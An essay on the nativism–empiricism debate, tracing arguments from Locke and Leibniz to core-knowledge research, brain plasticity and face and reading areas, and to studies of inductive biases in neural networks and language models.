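John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) begins with an attack on innate principles. Their defenders argued that all people accept certain truths, such as "it is impossible for the same thing to be and not to be", so the mind must be born with them. Locke replied that even universal agreement would not prove these truths innate if people could have come to agree in some other way. He argued that a creature that can see gets its ideas of colours from objects, so it would be pointless to suppose it was born with them.

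Locke also denied that everyone agrees, since young children have no notion of such principles. A nativist might answer that children have the capacity to know them, but people have the capacity to know every truth they ever learn, so by that standard all their knowledge would be innate. People do accept the principles as soon as they understand the words, but they accept just as quickly that one and two make three and that white is not black. If quick acceptance showed that a truth was innate, the list of innate truths would have no end.

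Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written in about 1704. He conceded that general agreement is only a sign of innateness, and remarked that smoking tobacco had spread to almost all nations in less than a century. He argued that the senses supply only particular instances, and that no number of instances can show that something must be so. Since we do know that some things must be so, he concluded, the mind has to contribute something of its own. He added that a principle can be in the mind unnoticed, since people constantly rely on the law of contradiction without attending to it.

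Leibniz answered the objection about capacities by comparing the mind to a block of marble whose veins already trace the figure of Hercules. A sculptor still has to work to uncover the figure, but this block is disposed to become Hercules in a way that a uniform block is not. An innate idea can therefore be a disposition, which is more than a bare capacity to learn but less than a finished belief. It is hard to find out which dispositions are innate, and we can't do so from universal agreement.

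Daniel Dennett offered a modern version of Locke's first objection in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). As far as he knew, hunters in every culture throw their spears with the pointed end first, but this doesn't establish that there is a gene for doing so, because anyone can learn which way works by trying both. Hilary Putnam had made a similar point about language in 1967. According to Sacramento State's *Three Nonnativist Replies*, he suggested that some features are common to all languages because they are useful, and others because all languages descend from a single ancestor.

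Dennett thought the best evidence of inheritance would be shared quirks that usefulness can't explain. Suppose a custom could take ten equally good forms, and five societies develop it independently. The chance that all five settle on the same form is 1 in 10,000. A spear has only one good form, so five societies will agree on it whatever they have inherited. Even a shared quirk is good evidence only if the societies were independent and nothing in their surroundings favoured that form.

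A trait can also have an innate basis without being universal. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* gives lullabies as an example. People sing them in a wide range of societies, but the Northern Aché of Paraguay are one exception. Their ancestors probably sang lullabies but gave them up as other elaborate customs disappeared. The Northern Aché may well have the same predisposition to sing lullabies as everyone else.

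### The modern case for nativism

Today neither empiricists nor nativists think the mind starts as a blank slate. Margolis and Laurence's *In Defense of Nativism* points out that something innate has to explain why people learn about the world and rocks don't. The two sides disagree about what is in the acquisition base, Margolis and Laurence's term for the psychological structures that we use to acquire all the others and that we don't acquire by any psychological process. Empiricists think it contains a few general-purpose systems, which we use to learn about both grammar and the behaviour of solid objects. Nativists think it also contains many systems that are each specific to one subject. Nativists can therefore say that people learn most of what they know. For instance, a person has to learn each new face, but might do so with a system that only learns faces.

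The main nativist argument is the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that learners end up with more than a general-purpose learning system could have extracted from their experience. Margolis and Laurence describe a clear case from the work of Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, who raised squirrels away from other squirrels and without any solid objects to handle. When he gave them nuts, they made the usual motions of digging a hole, covering the nut and patting down the earth, even on a solid floor where they could not dig. They had never seen another squirrel do this, and the motions achieved nothing there, so neither imitation nor reward explains them.

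Their example from human language is closer to what nativists want to explain. Some English-speaking children go through a stage of asking questions like "What do you think what Cookie Monster eats?" Adults don't talk like this, so the children aren't copying them. The children repeat a single question word but not a phrase, so they don't say "Which Smurf do you think which Smurf is wearing roller skates?" The same pattern is correct in German, where a speaker can repeat the word for "who" but not the phrase for "whose book". This is close to the kind of quirk that Dennett asked for, since the repetition adds nothing to the meaning. A general preference for repeating only short items might still produce the same pattern, and an empiricist could test that by looking for the preference outside language.

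Outside grammar, the leading nativist theory of concepts is core knowledge, which Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, traces mainly to the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke. Carey proposes three innate systems, for objects, for agents with minds and for number. Each takes sensory input and produces abstract concepts that can't be defined by colours, shapes and other sensory qualities. Spelke proposes six, for objects, places, number, the forms of things, agents and social beings. Both leave much to learning. For example, children have to build the concept of a whole number, because Carey's innate number system doesn't include it. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate*, think that even six systems are too few.

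Cain illustrates the evidence with an experiment by Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985). Infants a few months old watched a screen turn through 180 degrees, rising from a table like a drawbridge and falling flat on the other side. They watched until they were bored. The researchers then put a block in the screen's path, where the rising screen would hide it. In one scene, the screen stopped when it reached the block. In the other, the researchers secretly removed the block and the screen went all the way over, as if through a solid object.

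The infants looked longer at the second scene. A preference for new movements would have led them to look longer at the first, because they were already bored with the screen's movement in the second. Baillargeon and her colleagues concluded that the infants expected the hidden block to still be there and to stop the screen. Critics have a simpler explanation. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999) found that infants tend to look longer at a screen that turns through 180 degrees even when there is no block, perhaps because it moves for longer.

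The infants' age matters too, because a five-month-old who has been awake for eight hours a day has had about 1,200 hours of experience, and almost every scene it has watched contained solid objects. Khalidi (2001), in *Innateness and Domain Specificity*, describes a comparison by Spelke that tries to allow for this. Infants seem to understand by about two and a half months that objects are solid and move along continuous paths, but they don't grasp the effects of gravity and inertia until about six months. Since they see at least as much evidence of gravity as of solidity, Spelke inferred that more of their understanding of solidity is innate. This argument is stronger than one from early age alone, because it compares two things that infants have had the same time to learn. But it assumes that both are equally easy to learn from the same amount of evidence, which nobody has shown.

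Researchers know more exactly what the learner received in some cases of language learning. Khalidi cites deaf children whose parents signed inconsistently because they were hearing or had learned to sign late. The children developed a more systematic grammar than their parents'. They must have added the extra structure themselves, although a general tendency to turn frequent patterns into rules could account for part of it.

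### Universality as one argument among seven

Laurence and Margolis (2024), in *The Building Blocks of Thought*, include universality among seven arguments for innate concepts and specialised learning systems. The others concern early development, animals, how learners first come to represent a subject, the wiring of the brain, the readiness to learn some things more easily than others, and quirks of thought and behaviour. They combine the seven into one inference to the best explanation, so the case for innateness doesn't rest on universality alone. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, reasons similarly from three kinds of evidence. The knowledge should be the sort that natural selection would have favoured, it should emerge reliably in very different conditions, and it should appear in infancy before there has been much chance to learn it.

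Combining arguments is a good response to Locke's objection if the other arguments cover cases where shared experience is missing. Everyone grows up among solid objects, so we can't tell whether people learn to believe in them just because everyone does. We could learn more from an animal raised without such objects. But the argument from early development shares a weakness with the argument from universality. If solid objects are common enough for everyone to learn about them, they are probably also common enough for infants to learn about them early. Universality and early development would then have the same explanation, and finding both would be little better evidence of innateness than finding one, much as ten training runs on the same data can provide little more evidence than one.

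Khalidi also discusses a more direct answer to the objection, from George Botterill and Peter Carruthers (1999). They find it implausible that general learning would give people the same detailed mental organisation when their experiences are so diverse. This argument has some force for abilities that depend on experiences that vary. A child in the Arctic and a child on the savannah see different animals and use different tools, so if they classified living things in the same detailed way, that would need explaining. The argument has much less force for the belief that unsupported objects fall.

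### Empiricist replies

Nativists now rely heavily on the poverty of the stimulus, so empiricists have tried to show that the stimulus is richer than it looks or that general learning is more powerful. One reply is that all learning goes beyond the evidence. After tasting a few curries, a person can recognise one they have never tried, and it would be absurd to posit an innate system for curry. Margolis and Laurence answer that this misses the point, which is whether a general-purpose system would go beyond the evidence in the same way that children do. Their answer seems right, but it makes the nativist argument harder to complete, because a nativist has to know what the best general-purpose system could learn from a child's experience.

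Another reply, made by Locke and more recently by Jesse Prinz, is that once nativists accept that people learn a great deal, it would be simpler to say that they learn everything. Cain points out that it isn't obvious which theory is simpler. Spiders don't learn to spin webs, and the human body consists of specialised organs that evolved for different jobs, so a mind without specialised parts would be an exception that needs explaining.

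The same evidence often fits both sides of the dispute. Lillard (1998), in *The source of universal concepts*, argues that the anthropologist Scott Atran's evidence for innate principles of biology could just as well support learning. Similarly, Sampson, in *Linguistic universals as evidence for empiricism*, reports Noam Chomsky's argument that universal properties of languages require a nativist view of the mind but, as his title indicates, takes those properties to favour empiricism. Whether something is universal and whether it is innate are largely independent questions. All languages could share a feature because it is useful, and children could need innate help to learn grammar even if languages had very little in common.

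### What "innate" means

Some arguments for innateness succeed only because of how "innate" is defined. Carruthers reports that the philosopher Paul Griffiths found three ideas mixed together in ordinary use of the word: a trait develops in a wide range of environments, all members of the species have it, and it is an adaptation. Griffiths gave real examples of traits that fit some of these ideas but not others, and he recommended dropping the word.

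The belief that water is wet is a useful test for a definition of innateness. Practically everyone acquires it, whatever their culture, but they learn it by touching water.

| A trait is innate if... | Is the belief that water is wet innate? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It develops in almost any environment | Yes | Includes things that everyone learns |
| It would arise even from very limited experience | Hardly at all | Needs a way to compare what goes in with what comes out |
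| It develops normally and has no psychological explanation | No | Depends on what counts as normal and as psychological |
| People don't learn it | No | Depends on what counts as learning |

The first definition gives the wrong answer and is hard to repair. Requiring that the trait also develop without water would not help, because nobody survives without it. Someone who accepts this definition can infer almost immediately that a universal trait is innate, but that conclusion leaves open whether people learn the trait, which is what nativists and empiricists disagree about.

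The second definition, Khalidi's, allows innateness to come in degrees, so that a trait is more innate the less experience it needs. The third comes from Richard Samuels (2002), who saw that it could wrongly count some effects of brain damage as innate. Brain damage can make people believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse, and this belief has a neurological cause but no psychological explanation. He excluded such cases by requiring normal development. As Carruthers reports, J. Brendan Ritchie (2021) objected that depression is common in adolescents and often lacks a psychological explanation, but nobody calls it innate. Ritchie's own proposal, the last in the table, defines learning broadly as any process that extracts information from input according to rules.

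Carruthers adopts Ritchie's definition of innate as not learned, which fits the debate best. Under this definition, universality is only evidence of innateness, because everyone might have learned the same trait. An innate trait in this sense doesn't have to be present at birth or permanent. For example, Carruthers notes that people innately dislike bitter tastes but can learn to enjoy them.

### Innate, domain-specific and modular

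Cognitive scientists often treat innateness, domain specificity and modularity as if they occurred together. Khalidi accepts that every module is domain-specific, but he argues that an ability can be innate without being domain-specific or modular, and that a learned ability can be both. He thinks the most important feature of a domain-specific ability is that it doesn't readily generalise to other subjects. For example, the vervet monkeys studied by the zoologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth seem to grasp cause and reciprocity when they deal with each other, but not when they deal with other species or with objects.

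An innate ability doesn't have to be domain-specific. If people are born with a tendency to use certain rules of inference, they will use those rules to think about animals, tools and neighbours. A domain-specific ability doesn't have to be modular either. Khalidi cites Samuels's "library model", in which the mind has innate bodies of knowledge on particular subjects but reasons about all of them with the same general mechanisms.

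The most important case for the argument from recurrence is an ability that is domain-specific but learned. Khalidi asks us to imagine that psychologists find a chess module in all expert chess players and nobody else. We could reasonably think that practice, coaching and books had produced it, even though every expert has it. If every human being had the same module, we would have some reason to think it innate. The inference to innateness therefore depends on universality, not on modularity, and Khalidi adds in a note that even universality may not be enough. So of the four steps, establishing step 3 does not help establish step 4.

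Khalidi thinks people associate innateness with domain-specific abilities because innateness is easier to test in those abilities. Researchers can find out fairly easily whether a deaf child has ever seen fluent signing, but listing every occasion on which a child might have learned to generalise from examples is nearly impossible.

The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith went further and argued in *Beyond Modularity* (1992) that modules can result from development. On her account, an infant's brain starts with slight biases that make some circuits better suited than others to a certain kind of input. The better-suited circuit handles more of that input, improves at it and gradually becomes specialised. An adult can then have something like one of Fodor's modules for a task without having been born with one.

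Her work on Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, shows why this matters. Adults with the condition tend to have much better language than their other abilities would suggest, and they are poor with numbers. Psychologists had taken this as evidence that the condition spares an innate language module and damages one for number. But Paterson, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues (1999) found that toddlers with the condition were well behind in vocabulary and did well at telling small numbers of objects apart. If the adult pattern came from innate modules that were intact or damaged from the start, the toddlers should have shown it too.

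### How freely the cortex can change

Empiricists often appeal to the brain's plasticity, its ability to reorganise in response to experience or injury. If any part of the cortex can do any job, there is little room for innate specialised circuits. *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity* (Laurence and Margolis, 2015) discusses the most famous case, in which researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The auditory cortex developed groups of cells that responded to the orientation of lines, as visual cortex does, and the grown ferrets could approach objects they could detect only by sight.

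Laurence and Margolis reply that plasticity has limits that favour nativism. In the ferrets, the later stages of auditory processing stayed largely as they were, and the early stages of hearing and vision may perform similar computations. They also describe mice with a mutation that blocked all signals between neurons. The mice died at birth, but their brains had developed almost normally, with the usual cortical layers and nerve fibres running to the right places. The brain's overall layout evidently doesn't depend on experience. But because the mice never used their brains, the result isn't evidence about what the cortex would have gone on to compute.

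Their best evidence about function comes from people who have been blind from birth or early childhood. Renier and colleagues (2010) played piano chords from different places and asked these participants to compare either the chords or their locations. A brain area that helps sighted people locate objects by eye was more active when the blind participants judged location. The same happened when they judged which finger the experimenters had touched. The area seems to serve the same function with a different kind of input.

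Laurence and Margolis take such results as support for innate concepts and special-purpose learning systems, but the results more directly support a narrower conclusion. The blind participants had spent decades locating things by sound and touch, so they could have learned this ability. However, they are unlikely to have learned where in the brain it should go, so something that develops without vision must have determined its location.

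### An area for reading

Reading provides a cleaner test, because we know it isn't innate. Skilled readers have a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere, the visual word form area, that responds more to written words than to most other images. It is in much the same place in different people, including readers of scripts as different as English and Chinese. But writing is only a little over 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so there has been far too little time for an area to evolve for reading.

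The area also has some of the marks of a module. Skilled readers can't help reading a word they look at, so they are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. An ability can therefore be learned, domain-specific and partly modular, and still turn up in the same place in everyone who has it. Literacy is a real counterpart to Khalidi's chess module. It is also one of the "glaring counterexamples" that *Beyond Newton* (2024) raises against the assumption that cognitive science studies human universals.

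Experience with letters alone doesn't explain the word area's constant location. Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. At five, the future word area didn't yet respond specially to letters. But its connections to the rest of the brain already differed from those of the neighbouring cortex, and the researchers could use them to predict where each child's word area would appear. A plausible explanation is that reading has to link detailed vision with language, and only a few places are well connected to both.

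Vision may not even be necessary. Reich and colleagues (2011) found that people blind from birth activate the same region when they read Braille by touch. But Kim and colleagues (2017) found that in blind people the region also responds to the grammar of spoken sentences, which it does much less in sighted people. This partial change in function is hard to explain for a nativist who thinks that each area inherits a fixed function, and easier to explain if the area inherits its connections.

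### Areas for faces

Faces are a better candidate for innate content, because primates have needed to recognise each other for millions of years. Humans and macaques both have areas in the temporal lobe that respond much more to faces than to other objects, and these areas are in similar places in different individuals.

Arcaro and colleagues (2017) tested whether face areas develop without experience of faces. They raised monkeys by hand from birth, and the caretakers wore welding masks so that the monkeys never saw a face. Later brain scans didn't show the usual face areas, but they did show a normal map of the visual field and areas that responded to hands, which the monkeys had seen constantly. The monkeys also preferred to look at hands, whereas ordinary monkeys look mainly at faces.

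Arcaro's group explained this with a coarse innate bias, which doesn't require an inherited template of a face. Monkeys are born with a map of the visual field, and some parts of it represent the centre of gaze in fine detail. Ordinary monkeys look straight at faces, so faces fall on the same part of the map, and the cortex there becomes specialised for them.

Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) reported evidence that seems to conflict with this. They asked people who had been blind from birth to feel 3D-printed models of faces and other things, such as hands and chairs, while lying in a scanner. Many of them had a region that responded more to faces, in about the same place as the face area of sighted people. The blind participants had never looked at anything, so a bias in where people look can't explain the region.

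The two results are compatible because the groups lacked different kinds of experience. The monkeys could see but had never seen a face, while the blind participants had never seen anything but had touched faces and heard people speak all their lives. A face area may need experience of faces, through any sense, and its connections may determine where it forms. The table compares this explanation with two others.

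| What is inherited | Word area in the same place in different readers | No face areas in the monkeys | Responses to touched faces in blind people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, such as a template of a face | Doesn't explain it, since writing is too recent | Unexpected | Expected, if touch can reach the template |
| Long-range wiring | Expected | Expected, if experience has to fill in the content | Expected |
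| A coarse visual bias, such as one towards the centre of gaze | Expected | Expected | Unexpected |

Inherited wiring explains the evidence best, but the alternatives remain possible. Arcaro's group noted that experience might be necessary to maintain face areas rather than to form them, in which case the monkeys could have started with a template and lost it. Their behavioural results also conflict with an earlier study. Sugita (2008) raised monkeys without faces for 6 to 24 months and found that they still preferred to look at pictures of faces and could tell them apart. He didn't scan their brains, so his monkeys may have done this without a specialised area. Human newborns also turn towards simple face-like patterns within hours of birth, which suggests an inherited bias in attention. Such a bias could coexist with inherited wiring and would ensure that infants get the experience they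 need.

The wiring explanation also has a weakness, because every part of the cortex has distinctive connections. Once an area has appeared, a researcher can nearly always find a connection that seems to explain its location. Saygin's study avoids this problem because it used the connections to predict where the word area would form. An equivalent study of faces would scan infants soon after birth and predict from their connections where each one's face area will be.

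## Inferences between minds and networks with different inductive biases

Researchers can train a network without language, or give two networks different endowments and the same training, but they cannot do the equivalent with children. Networks are therefore well suited to testing step 4 of the argument from recurrence, the claim that something already in place before training favoured a circuit or its content. Before running such a test, researchers have to decide what counts as a network's endowment.

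### What a network starts with

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function of four things,

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. Marcus applied this to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", but its programmers had built in the rules of Go, the layout of the board, a method of searching ahead through possible moves, and convolution, which looks for the same patterns everywhere on the board. They also built in the symmetry of Go under rotation and reflection, and left this out for chess, which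 lacks it.

In an ordinary network, a includes the optimiser and the training objective, r includes the architecture, and k is whatever knowledge the starting weights contain. Random weights contain almost none, but when a developer trains an existing model further, the starting weights are the pretrained ones, which contain a great deal. Whether a feature is innate therefore depends on which period of training we mean. For example, if a model learns a quote detector from web pages and a hospital later fine-tunes the model on medical records, the detector is innate with respect to the fine-tuning.

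The parts of a network's endowment, such as its architecture and initial weights, can also substitute for one another. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) notes that suitable initial weights can give a single architecture very different inductive biases, and asks whether they can override the architecture's influence entirely. If they can, we can't infer a network's biases from its architecture alone.

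### Why more seeds don't help

*Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023) trained 48 copies of a 12-layer GPT-2 on the same Wikipedia text, each from a different seed, and tested them every 100 steps on 96 linguistic skills. Every copy eventually scored above chance on 64 of these skills, and the copies learned them in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. For three skills, the paper also compared the copies' learning order with the order in which Hebrew-speaking children start to produce related constructions: simple sentences, then questions, then relative clauses. The order matched the children's in 46 of the 48 copies.

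Three skills can be learned in six orders, so Evanson and colleagues put the probability of 46 copies matching the children's order by chance at (1/6)⁴⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁶. That calculation treats the copies as independent, but they shared an architecture and training text. If those determine the order, the experiment amounts to a single draw, which would match the children's order one time in six.

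Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say why the order is so consistent. The models may learn simple sentences first because they are more common in the text or because they are easier to process. Training with more seeds wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

To separate the effects of the learner and the data, researchers need to vary each independently. They could train transformers and LSTMs on two kinds of text, with ten seeds for each of the four combinations. If a feature appears in every run on the first text and in no run on the second, the data determine it. If it appears in every transformer and no LSTM, the architecture determines it. If it appears only in transformers trained on the first text, it depends on both, and we can't sensibly ask what share is innate. Few studies include all four combinations, but several change one factor while holding the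 other fixed.

### Faces without training

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, made the most drastic change to the training data by removing it. They gave the image classifier AlexNet random weights and showed it faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other images. We would expect at most about 43 by chance, since they used a threshold of p < 0.001 with no correction for the number of units. The units responded much less to scrambled faces, so they didn't simply detect eyes or the texture of skin.

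These units appear in every random network without any learning, so their selectivity is innate if "innate" means "not learned". But nothing in the network favours faces in particular. In one of the analyses, 465 units were selective for faces and 772 for horns. When Baek and colleagues showed the networks photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, they found selective units for 39 kinds, which tended to be objects with simple shapes that were easy to tell apart from the rest. Faces share a simple layout, so random weights easily produce units that prefer them. Number may be a similar case, since *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes earlier work that found number-selective units in untrained networks. A nativist who thinks evolution prepared the mind for faces or number would need evidence beyond selectivity that arises as a by-product of random weights.

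The untrained network doesn't use its face units either. To detect faces, Baek and colleagues had to train a separate classifier on the units' responses, and this classifier learned which responses indicated a face. A classifier that used only the units selective for other objects also worked, so the face units have no established function even though they respond selectively to faces.

Baek and colleagues then trained the network on three sets of images. Face selectivity fell after training on photographs with no recognisable faces, much as face areas fail to appear in monkeys raised without seeing faces. It also fell after training on an ordinary set, which contains faces but has no category for them, and rose when the researchers added face images to that set. Seeing faces evidently isn't enough to preserve the selectivity if the task doesn't reward recognising them.

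The architecture also accounts for part of the resemblance between networks and brains. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* found that an untrained architecture had some similarity to human brain activity during object recognition. However, the order of the network's layers matched the order of the brain's visual areas only after training on object categories.

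### Faces and objects together

Changing the task can produce something closer to a module. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, compared networks trained to recognise faces, objects or both. Networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and vice versa. Networks trained on both developed separate systems for faces and objects in their final stages, while the early stages remained general. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees.

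Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, says in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* that they "didn't build anything face-ish" into the network. Training on two sufficiently different tasks was enough for these networks to develop a specialised face system (something like step 3), although nothing specific to faces was in place beforehand (step 4).

Kanwisher also concludes that the brain has a separate system for faces because that is what an optimised solution looks like. This is a plausible explanation of why the separation is useful, but it doesn't explain how the separation arises in a person. It could be innate, the result of millions of years of natural selection, or each infant could develop it through learning.

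### Choosing the starting weights

Researchers can also keep the data fixed and change what the learner brings to it. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this by preparing the starting weights of an LSTM. They began with a Bayesian model whose prior gives higher probability to artificial languages with short definitions. An example is the language (AB)+, which consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They then drew thousands of languages from this prior and used each one to improve the starting weights, which we can call θ. In its simplest form, the method trains a copy of the network on a few strings from one language, which moves the copy's weights to

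θ′ = θ − α∇L_train(θ),

where ∇L_train is the gradient of the copy's error and α is the size of the step. It then adjusts θ itself so that the next such copy will make fewer errors on new strings from that language. Over many languages, θ should approach a point from which the network can learn any language of this type quickly.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the result on 56 held-out languages. An LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner to reach the same score, while the prepared LSTM came close to the Bayesian learner. The two LSTMs had the same architecture and learned each language by the same procedure, so the starting weights must have caused the difference. The method worked less well for transformers, so the benefit of prepared weights also depends on the architecture. McCoy and Griffiths use the method as a tool and don't claim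 that people acquired their own biases this way.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, deny that the network has a prior at all, because a prior is a distribution over hypotheses and a set of starting weights is a single hypothesis. For example, suppose a learner has one adjustable number, and the right value for each task is always −3 or 3. A Bayesian learner can give each value a probability of 50% and rule out everything else. The best single starting point is probably 0, which is never right. A large network is less limited because its starting weights also affect which changes it makes most easily, but nothing guarantees that the resulting bias matches the intended prior.

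Their experiments support the objection. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on each test language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the network's error on new strings gradually rose, most clearly in languages where few of the test strings had appeared in training. A Bayesian learner normally resists this kind of overfitting.

They also tested the language AⁿBⁿ, in which some number of A's is followed by the same number of B's. After 1,000 training strings, the longest with n = 16, the prepared network scored perfectly on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it ended strings in the right place only up to n = 38, and stopped too early beyond that. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, which works for any n. Strings with n above 38 have a total probability of (2/3)³⁸ in this language,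 or about one in five million, so a test on typical strings would almost never reveal the difference.

Well and colleagues ran these tests on only one of the 40 published networks. Their results undermine the claim that this network learns as a Bayesian would, but not the comparison with random starting weights. The prepared weights made learning faster but did not ensure that the network learned the right rule.

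The training objective can matter as much as the starting weights. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe two studies of how networks turn statements into questions. A speaker turns "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" by moving the main verb. Moving the first "is" instead would produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" McCoy and colleagues (2018) found that recurrent networks learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same training data with a different objective, and their networks learned the rule based on sentence structure. Because the data fit both rules, the learner determined which one was learned.

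### Impossible languages

The opposite design keeps the learner fixed and changes the language. Some linguists hold that certain languages are impossible, meaning that people could in principle communicate in them but no child would naturally acquire them. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models learn such languages as easily as real ones and therefore can't explain human language.

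Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this by training small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it, such as one with the words in reverse. Futrell and Mahowald, two of the researchers, report that every altered version was harder to learn than English. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) reply that models often learn impossible languages as well as real ones, and that the ones that are harder to learn are just more complex or random.

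Whether this reply works depends on the alteration. A sentence of five different words has 120 possible orders, so shuffling it at random adds log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits, of uncertainty if the original order was fully predictable. Any learner will do worse on shuffled sentences, whatever its biases. But reversing a sentence adds no uncertainty, because the probability of the whole sentence is the same whichever end we start from. An ideal predictor would therefore have the same average error in both directions. If a network does worse on reversed text, the cause must be in the network or its training.

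*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found a large gap of this kind, with a final loss of 0.83 on natural text and 1.81 on reversed text. But each figure comes from a single model, so the size of the gap needs replication.

Studies of more languages give less support to the idea that models share our preferences. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that models don't learn all attested languages better than all impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that each real language tended to score close to its own altered versions, and that models often did better on the altered ones. The lack of a single cut-off between attested and impossible languages is weak evidence against shared preferences, because texts in two languages can differ in predictability for reasons unrelated to grammar. Cases where an altered version was easier than its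 original are stronger evidence, because the two versions share most of their vocabulary and content.

It also isn't clear that people would pass such a test. Futrell and Mahowald point out that volunteers in a study by Musso and colleagues (2003) learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. The volunteers used different brain regions for the two, according to *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. Futrell and Mahowald agree with *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) that the useful question is which biases explain a model's pattern of successes and failures. Answering it will require training several architectures on the same languages, because a study with one architecture can't show which part of the learner is responsible.

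### What language models show about nativism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, Steven Piantadosi argues that language models make so few grammatical errors that we should treat them as our best theory of language and give up the innate structure that generative linguists posit. Whether his argument succeeds depends on which nativist claim it addresses.

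| Claim | What a successful language model can show |
|---|---|
| Nobody could learn this rule from children's evidence without innate grammar | The claim is false, if the model had no innate grammar and no better evidence |
| Children have innate grammar | Very little, since they might have it even if they could manage without it |
| Children learn the rule the way the model does | Very little without evidence from children |

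Even refuting the first claim is difficult. Warstadt and Bowman (2022) suggest training models on text with the sentences that nativists consider necessary for learning a rule removed. If a model learns the rule anyway, those sentences weren't necessary, provided that the model had no other advantage over a child and wasn't already biased towards the rule. The second condition is hard to check. Nobody writes grammatical rules into a transformer, but attention makes it easy to link distant words, which many of those rules require.

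The largest models clearly fail the first condition. The encyclopedia cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At the upper figure, a child has heard 35 million words by age five, and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had roughly 300,000 times as much. King (2024) argues in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate* that models learn because their evidence is rich, whereas people learn despite poor evidence. He adds that people connect words to what they see and touch, and concludes that how models learn has no bearing on how people do.

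That conclusion is too strong for smaller models. Some models in the BabyLM challenge, trained on only 10 or 100 million tokens, learn a good deal of grammar, though the encyclopedia calls the results preliminary. We also don't know exactly how limited children's evidence is. For questions like the one about the barking dog, King reports one estimate of about 7,500 relevant examples by age three and another of one example every ten days, or about 110 in three years.

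A model can also get the right answers without knowing the rule. On the hardest of the three skills Evanson and colleagues tested, the models did well only if a noun near the verb had the same number as the subject. When the two nouns differed in number, accuracy was no better than chance. The models acquired the skills in the same order as children, but they had learned a shortcut for the last one. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument concerns what people know about their language, so models that produce the same sentences from different knowledge would not refute it. Gabe Dupre, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, expects such differences because text reflects people's beliefs and intentions as well as their grammar, and the most compact way to predict all of these together may not include grammar as a separate part. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, is more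 hopeful that experiments that control models' training data and intervene on their internal states can narrow down theories of how children learn.

Futrell and Mahowald make a more modest claim than Piantadosi. They accept that people may have innate biases, even ones specific to language, but think that language models widen the range of biases worth considering. Linguists have often treated innate grammar as a strict limit on which languages a child can consider. Networks instead have many soft preferences, such as for patterns that keep words that predict each other close together, and these preferences may be useful for much more than language. The evidence supports this claim much better than Piantadosi's, because this claim requires only that such learners are possible.

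The encyclopedia points out a tension between two uses of language models. To model human language well, they should learn human languages more easily than impossible ones, but to refute nativism, they should lack the biases that nativists attribute to children. A model can do both only if the biases that favour human languages are general ones. One way to check would be to test whether the same biases help networks learn music or computer code.

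### From human modules to modules in models

The inference can also run from people to networks. Han and colleagues found that tasks that rely on different brain networks in humans also rely on largely different neurons in language models. We might be able to use knowledge of the brain to decide where else to look for modules in a model, but this depends on why the brain has each module.

If the brain separates two tasks because they need different computations, as Kanwisher suggests for faces and objects, we should expect some separation in a network that does both. But a region's function may instead depend on its place in the brain's wiring, as the reading area's seems to. A transformer has no obvious counterpart to this, since all its components read from the same residual stream. Béna and Goodman also found that their small networks specialised mainly when resources were tight, so a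 model with plenty of spare capacity may never develop a module that a brain needs.

*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* trained networks to reproduce the responses of particular areas of the human brain. The network fitted to the face area was better at telling faces apart than networks fitted to other areas. This is good evidence that the face area's responses contain what face recognition needs, but not that networks develop such an area by themselves, because the researchers took the responses from people's brains.

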